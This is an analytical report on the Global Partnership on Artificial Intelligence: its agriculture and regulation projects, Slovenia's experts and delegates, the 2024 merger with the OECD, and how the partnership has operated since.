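Inma Martínez, an independent expert from Spain, and Daniela Rus of MIT led the farming project. They wanted a portal where farmers and cooperatives could look up how others had used AI and find suppliers. In 2022 they collected examples, such as sensors that track the ripeness of fruit during shipping. A grower in Latin America can use that data to prove to a European supermarket that the fruit arrived in good condition, which makes it harder for the buyer to back out of the order.

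Martínez and Rus (2022), in *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector*, also concluded that AI was not creating unemployment in farming, but their collection of successful deployments cannot support such a general claim. The more useful finding was that Japanese cooperatives share expensive machinery, which members book when they need it. Small farms elsewhere could get access to robots in the same way.

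The portal had a small budget. Universidad Loyola's *GPAI-Broad Adoption of AI by Agricultural & Farming SMEs* lists €25,000 from Inria for the second phase, which began in June 2023 and was to deliver a tested first version by December. The OECD's archive still describes the site as under construction in its summary of the November 2023 report. The only later item in the archive is a report on an online meeting that India's IT ministry held in April 2024 about AI for smallholders in the Global South. No evidence has surfaced that the farming portal opened to the public or that farmers used it.

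### Regulation and innovation

The fourth project returned to the subject of the group's 2020 advice to governments on how to regulate, but with a narrower aim. This time the group promised not to recommend a "best" policy or write standards. In 2022 it finished a set of principles and proposed two pieces of work for the following year.

One was a comparison of rules across countries and sectors, so that a company could see which rules applied to a given type of technology. It would have covered binding laws, such as the EU's then still proposed AI Act, and voluntary frameworks like those of Singapore and Japan. The other was a set of measures of regulation's effects on innovation, to be published with their data and assumptions so that governments could adapt them. GPAI also wanted examples from low- and middle-income countries.

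The comparison failed because too few experts took part. Their workload was probably one reason, since they were part-time volunteers and the comparison needed someone in each country who knew the local law and had time to write it up. The rules were also changing while the group worked, so any comparison would have needed regular updates.

The group then turned to a questionnaire on what it costs companies to comply with regulation. This was more realistic for volunteers, because the companies would supply the information. It could also have provided some of the data on regulation's effects that the group lacked when it gave advice in 2020. Compliance costs are only part of a rule's effects, though. A company can count the hours its staff spend on documentation, but it usually cannot tell how many customers a rule protected or whether it would have dropped a product anyway. Companies that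 dislike a rule also have a reason to report high costs, so the group would have needed to check the answers against invoices or staff records and survey similar companies in places without the rule.

No results from the questionnaire have been found, and it is not clear whether the group ever sent it out. The OECD's archive has an overview of the project from November 2023, which includes the plans for 2024, but nothing later about the project.

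## Slovenia's part in GPAI, from the founding to the merger with the OECD

Slovenia was the smallest of the fourteen countries that founded GPAI in June 2020, and the only EU member state among them from outside the G7. No known public account explains how it came to join them. Members had to support the OECD's AI principles, which Slovenia did, but so did dozens of countries that were not founders. UNESCO's choice of Ljubljana for its AI research centre may have helped, since it made Slovenia more visible in the field just as GPAI was forming.

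### What the government wanted

At the launch, Foreign Minister Anže Logar described membership as a chance to present Slovenia's know-how and its 40 years of AI research (The Slovenia Times, *Slovenia co-launching global AI initiative*). At the first plenary on 4 December 2020, the minister of public administration, Boštjan Koritnik, asked GPAI to concentrate on turning agreed principles into concrete solutions, and argued that partial solutions would not work because countries had to apply the principles in the same way (Koritnik, 2020, *The 2020 Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence plenary session*).

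Koritnik also described the national AI programme that Slovenia was then writing. It included a special commitment to the Slovenian language and cultural identity, and it relied on technical standards to help innovative small firms enter the market. Slovenia was due to hold the presidency of the EU Council in 2021 and planned to give AI particular attention. Koritnik offered the country as a link between international AI initiatives.

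That offer was reasonable for a state that already worked on AI in the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and UNESCO. But Koritnik's most definite commitment in the speech was that Slovenia would adopt good practices from GPAI, and he promised no money and proposed no project.

### The nine experts

Slovenia mainly contributed experts. GOV.SI's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence launches with key international partners* (2020) promised nine Slovenian experts for the working groups. The groups' printed membership lists for the Montreal summit contain nine Slovenian names, with Blaž Zupan on two lists. The right-hand column below comes from GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023).

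| Group | Slovenian experts in 2020 | Slovenian experts in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Ivan Bratko, University of Ljubljana; Luka Omladič, Institute of Applied Ethics | Bratko |
| Pandemic subgroup | Mario Poljak and Blaž Zupan, University of Ljubljana | Subgroup closed in 2022 |
| Data governance | Maja Bogataj Jančič, Intellectual Property Institute (co-chair); Matija Damjan, University of Ljubljana | Bogataj Jančič (co-chair) |
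| Future of work | Lilijana Šprah, research centre of the Slovenian Academy of Sciences and Arts; Petra Weingerl, University of Maribor | None |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Marko Grobelnik, Jožef Stefan Institute; Blaž Zupan | Grobelnik; Vili Podgorelec, University of Maribor |

According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the founding members designated the group's experts, except those UNESCO recommended, and all the experts acted "with full independence". If the other groups recruited in the same way, Slovenia nominated Grobelnik, because without him the lists would have only eight Slovenians.

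Bogataj Jančič, a copyright lawyer, had the most prominent position. She led the data governance group with Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute in London. The four main groups had eight co-chairs in 2020, and the other seven all came from G7 countries. A Ljubljana Forum biography dates her term from 2020 to 2023. GPAI thanked her as a former co-chair in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and she stayed in the group as an ordinary expert.

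By 2023 only four Slovenians were left in GPAI, probably mostly because a 2022 rule limited each member to three nominations. The fourth person may have still been serving an earlier term or may have applied directly.

The future-of-work group lost both its Slovenians. Weingerl had worked there in 2020 on bias and on a survey of AI in workplaces. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) describes the survey, which had gathered 53 cases by that November. The early results were encouraging, and some AI systems improved working conditions, for example. But many of the answers came from people committed to developing AI, and the group had sought varied cases rather than a representative sample, so the results are weak evidence about workplaces in general.

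### Two reports on data

Bogataj Jančič's group produced two papers in its first six months. She sat on the steering group for Wendehorst's *Framework Paper for GPAI Work on Data Governance* (2020), whose lead author, Christiane Wendehorst, is a professor of civil law in Vienna. The paper gave the group a common vocabulary and sorted its future work into three kinds of approach:

- technical, such as methods that protect privacy or detect bias
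- legal, such as the use of copyright and data protection law
- organisational, such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it concerns

The other paper, *The Role of Data in AI*, came from consultants led by the University of Edinburgh. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), which Bogataj Jančič introduced with Tennison, sets out the paper's recommendations. The consultants wanted anyone who creates a data set for AI to document where the data came from, who may use it, which groups it covers poorly and what the creator did about bias. A certification badge could then show that somebody had made these checks. They also wanted public support for data sets that don't interest private investors. During the pandemic, for instance, researchers lacked data combining patients' health records with genetic and socio-economic information.

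Privacy law, intellectual property and national control over data make it hard to share data across borders. The consultants suggested addressing these problems with more research into techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on separate data sets without moving the data. They also asked the group to study harm from data practices, including a possible conflict between open data and indigenous peoples' right to control data about themselves.

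Almost all of this was addressed to the working group itself, so it was more a work plan than advice to governments. It did fairly well as a plan. The OECD's archive on the *Working Group on Data Governance* includes a series of guides on "data justice" from 2022 and a 2023 trial of privacy techniques with two Singaporean bodies. It has no report on a shared catalogue of AI data, one of the options the consultants wanted the group to examine.

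Zupan was on the steering committee named in GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response Support Report*, which covered AI and COVID-19, and Poljak was an ordinary member of the subgroup. After a public call for bids, the committee chose a consultancy, The Future Society, from five bidders and supervised its work. The firm's project team included Nicolas Miailhe, a GPAI expert in the data governance group, so GPAI was paying the organisation of one of its own experts for advice.

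The consultants had seven weeks to review AI projects for fighting the pandemic. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) gives their main findings. Developers of AI for lung scans complained that they had to report to the American drug regulator whenever they retrained a model on new data. Chest images came mostly from Europe and the United States. In Mexico, the makers of one diagnostic tool could not persuade local hospitals that it would save doctors work.

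The consultants mainly recommended that GPAI help write a global framework for health data, support a single web portal for pandemic research, work on public acceptance of AI tools and vaccines, and set up task forces across its groups. Their case for the framework relied heavily on accounts from project leaders, who knew the obstacles well but had an obvious interest in lighter rules. Patients might have weighed privacy differently.

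Thirteen of the subgroup's 21 members then rated the proposals. The subgroup adopted the health data framework, a campaign to explain applications such as contact tracing, and direct help for promising projects, but did not make the portal a priority. The Edinburgh consultants had advised the data governance group to work with the subgroup on the portal. One person belonged to both groups and was responsible for keeping them in touch, but the groups' reports did not make clear who, if anyone, would take on the portal.

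### The government delegates

Koritnik spoke for Slovenia in 2020, and Ambassador Tadej Rupel did at the New Delhi summit in December 2023. Much of the routine work probably fell to Samo Zorc, a computer scientist and senior adviser at the Ministry of Digital Transformation. OECD's *Samo Zorc* lists him as Slovenia's representative in GPAI, in the Council of Europe's AI committee and in AIGO, the OECD's working party of governments on AI. Zorc also led the preparation of the 2021 national AI programme, which Koritnik had announced, and headed both the ministries' joint group on Slovenia's position in the AI Act negotiations and the national standards committee on AI.

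Because the same official, Zorc, took part in so many of these bodies, Slovenia could in practice do some of the linking that Koritnik had offered. There is no public record of what Zorc argued for in GPAI, so it is impossible to tell whether he did any of this linking.

Martin Marzidovsek, the ministry adviser from Grobelnik's institute and a former member of parliament, also represents Slovenia in GPAI. According to his OECD biography, he is also Slovenia's deputy representative on the EU's AI Board, which helps apply the AI Act, and a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI. Neither his biography nor Zorc's is dated, so the two may have shared the GPAI work or done it one after the other.

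### Why GPAI merged with the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was that an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, was due to expire in December 2023. Members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement that year, according to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), which does not give the reason. They extended the old arrangement by six months, and a group that initially had 18 members met five times to find a permanent solution.

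The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The member governments chose the joint body on 7 March 2024. They expected it to cut costs and duplication, bring in more countries and connect the experts' projects with the OECD's policy work. India, which held the chair, announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. GOV.SI's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* welcomed the merger and praised the Slovenian experts for their active part in three of the four groups, all except the one on the future of work.

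GPAI's expert groups merged with ONE AI, the OECD's network, into a single expert community. Governments nominate its members, and the secretariat may invite others. Experts no longer serve three-year terms, and the concept note set no new limit.

More importantly, the experts lost control over publication. Under the old rules, project leaders approved the final text of a report, and governments could only comment. Now a report can carry the GPAI name only if the plenary of all member governments approves it by consensus, so a single government can stop it. An approved report has the backing of every member, which no earlier GPAI report had. Experts also used to hold half the seats on the committee that drew up the work plan. The groups' co-chairs now sit on a steering group that prepares decisions but does not make them, and they attend the plenary as observers.

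The support centres in Montreal and Paris and a newer one in Tokyo kept their national funding. Each received a seat on the steering group and may propose practical projects. These projects need the plenary's approval to use the GPAI name.

The OECD moved the old reports to an archive on its website. According to a note there, members did not approve the reports, which "should not be considered to reflect their positions". Governments had never had to approve GPAI's reports, so the note changed little for the older ones. It also covers work that experts finished after the merger, including two reports on AI safety from 2025. The 2020 advice on AI regulation is not OECD policy, even though it appears on an OECD page.

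### Criticism of GPAI and the replies

Shortly before GPAI's launch, Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, called its progress "slow, too slow" in Science|Business' *AI struggles to prove its worth in the face of COVID-19*. Senior officials were busy with the pandemic, and Quirion thought the United States did not treat the project as a priority. The United States joined at the launch a few weeks later, which answers part of the complaint. His criticism can't be used to judge GPAI's results, because there were none yet.

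Inma Martínez, who chaired the plenary of experts in 2023 and co-led the farming project, made the strongest claims for GPAI's influence. She wrote in the experts' annual report that some of their work had been presented to the US Congress and the European Commission and "incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She added that the G7 had turned to GPAI in May 2023 for help with generative AI, and that the experts were preparing 18 solutions for the G7's ten areas of concern. In *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the OECD also credits GPAI's work on social media with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process for advanced AI.

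The G7's request is good evidence that governments took GPAI seriously. The claims about legislation are harder to assess because neither Martínez nor the OECD cites a specific clause. The best candidate for such influence is a GPAI paper of July 2023, which argued that companies should release powerful models only together with a means of detecting their output. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. But many people were asking for such a rule in 2023, and EU lawmakers could easily have written it without GPAI. Showing that GPAI influenced the rule would require drafts or testimony from the negotiators.

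The same annual report has signs of weakness that Martínez did not dwell on. Canada and France supplied the basic project budget, and the 12 new projects proposed for 2024 needed extra money from other members. At a workshop in Montreal in September 2023, the organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people wanted to attend, although climate was one of GPAI's four priorities. Members also wanted to reduce duplication with the OECD, which implies some criticism of GPAI. On balance, GPAI seems to have been a useful meeting place that produced many reports but had a modest, mostly unproven effect on policy.

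### The merged partnership in 2025 and 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries, including Slovenia, and the European Union. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describes a plenary that meets twice a year, a steering group that works between its meetings, and a council of ministers, which met in New Delhi in February 2026 alongside India's AI summit. Countries that want to join must support the OECD's AI principles, be able to nominate suitable experts and pay €20,000 a year. The expert community has more than 500 members, over three times as many as in 2023.

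The three centres run practical work under a separate label, "GPAI Associated Projects". The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine in 2026, including mentoring for teams that build responsible AI, a guide to sharing government data and a network of laboratories that study AI in the workplace. The guide continues a project of Bogataj Jančič's old group.

Some of the newer ideas came from a workshop of more than 170 people in Tokyo in May 2025. OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025) reports that one of the workshop's four themes was making different countries' AI rules compatible. Participants suggested a comparison of governance tools, similar to the one the innovation group had abandoned for lack of experts. Another theme, AI for less widely used languages and cultures, became an associated project in 2026. This project is the closest GPAI has come to addressing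 Koritnik's concern for Slovenian, but no Slovenian participant is known.

The OECD's website lists Zorc and Marzidovsek as the government representatives and still lists Bogataj Jančič as a data governance expert. Grobelnik belonged to both expert networks that merged, so he probably became a member of the new community unless he chose to leave.
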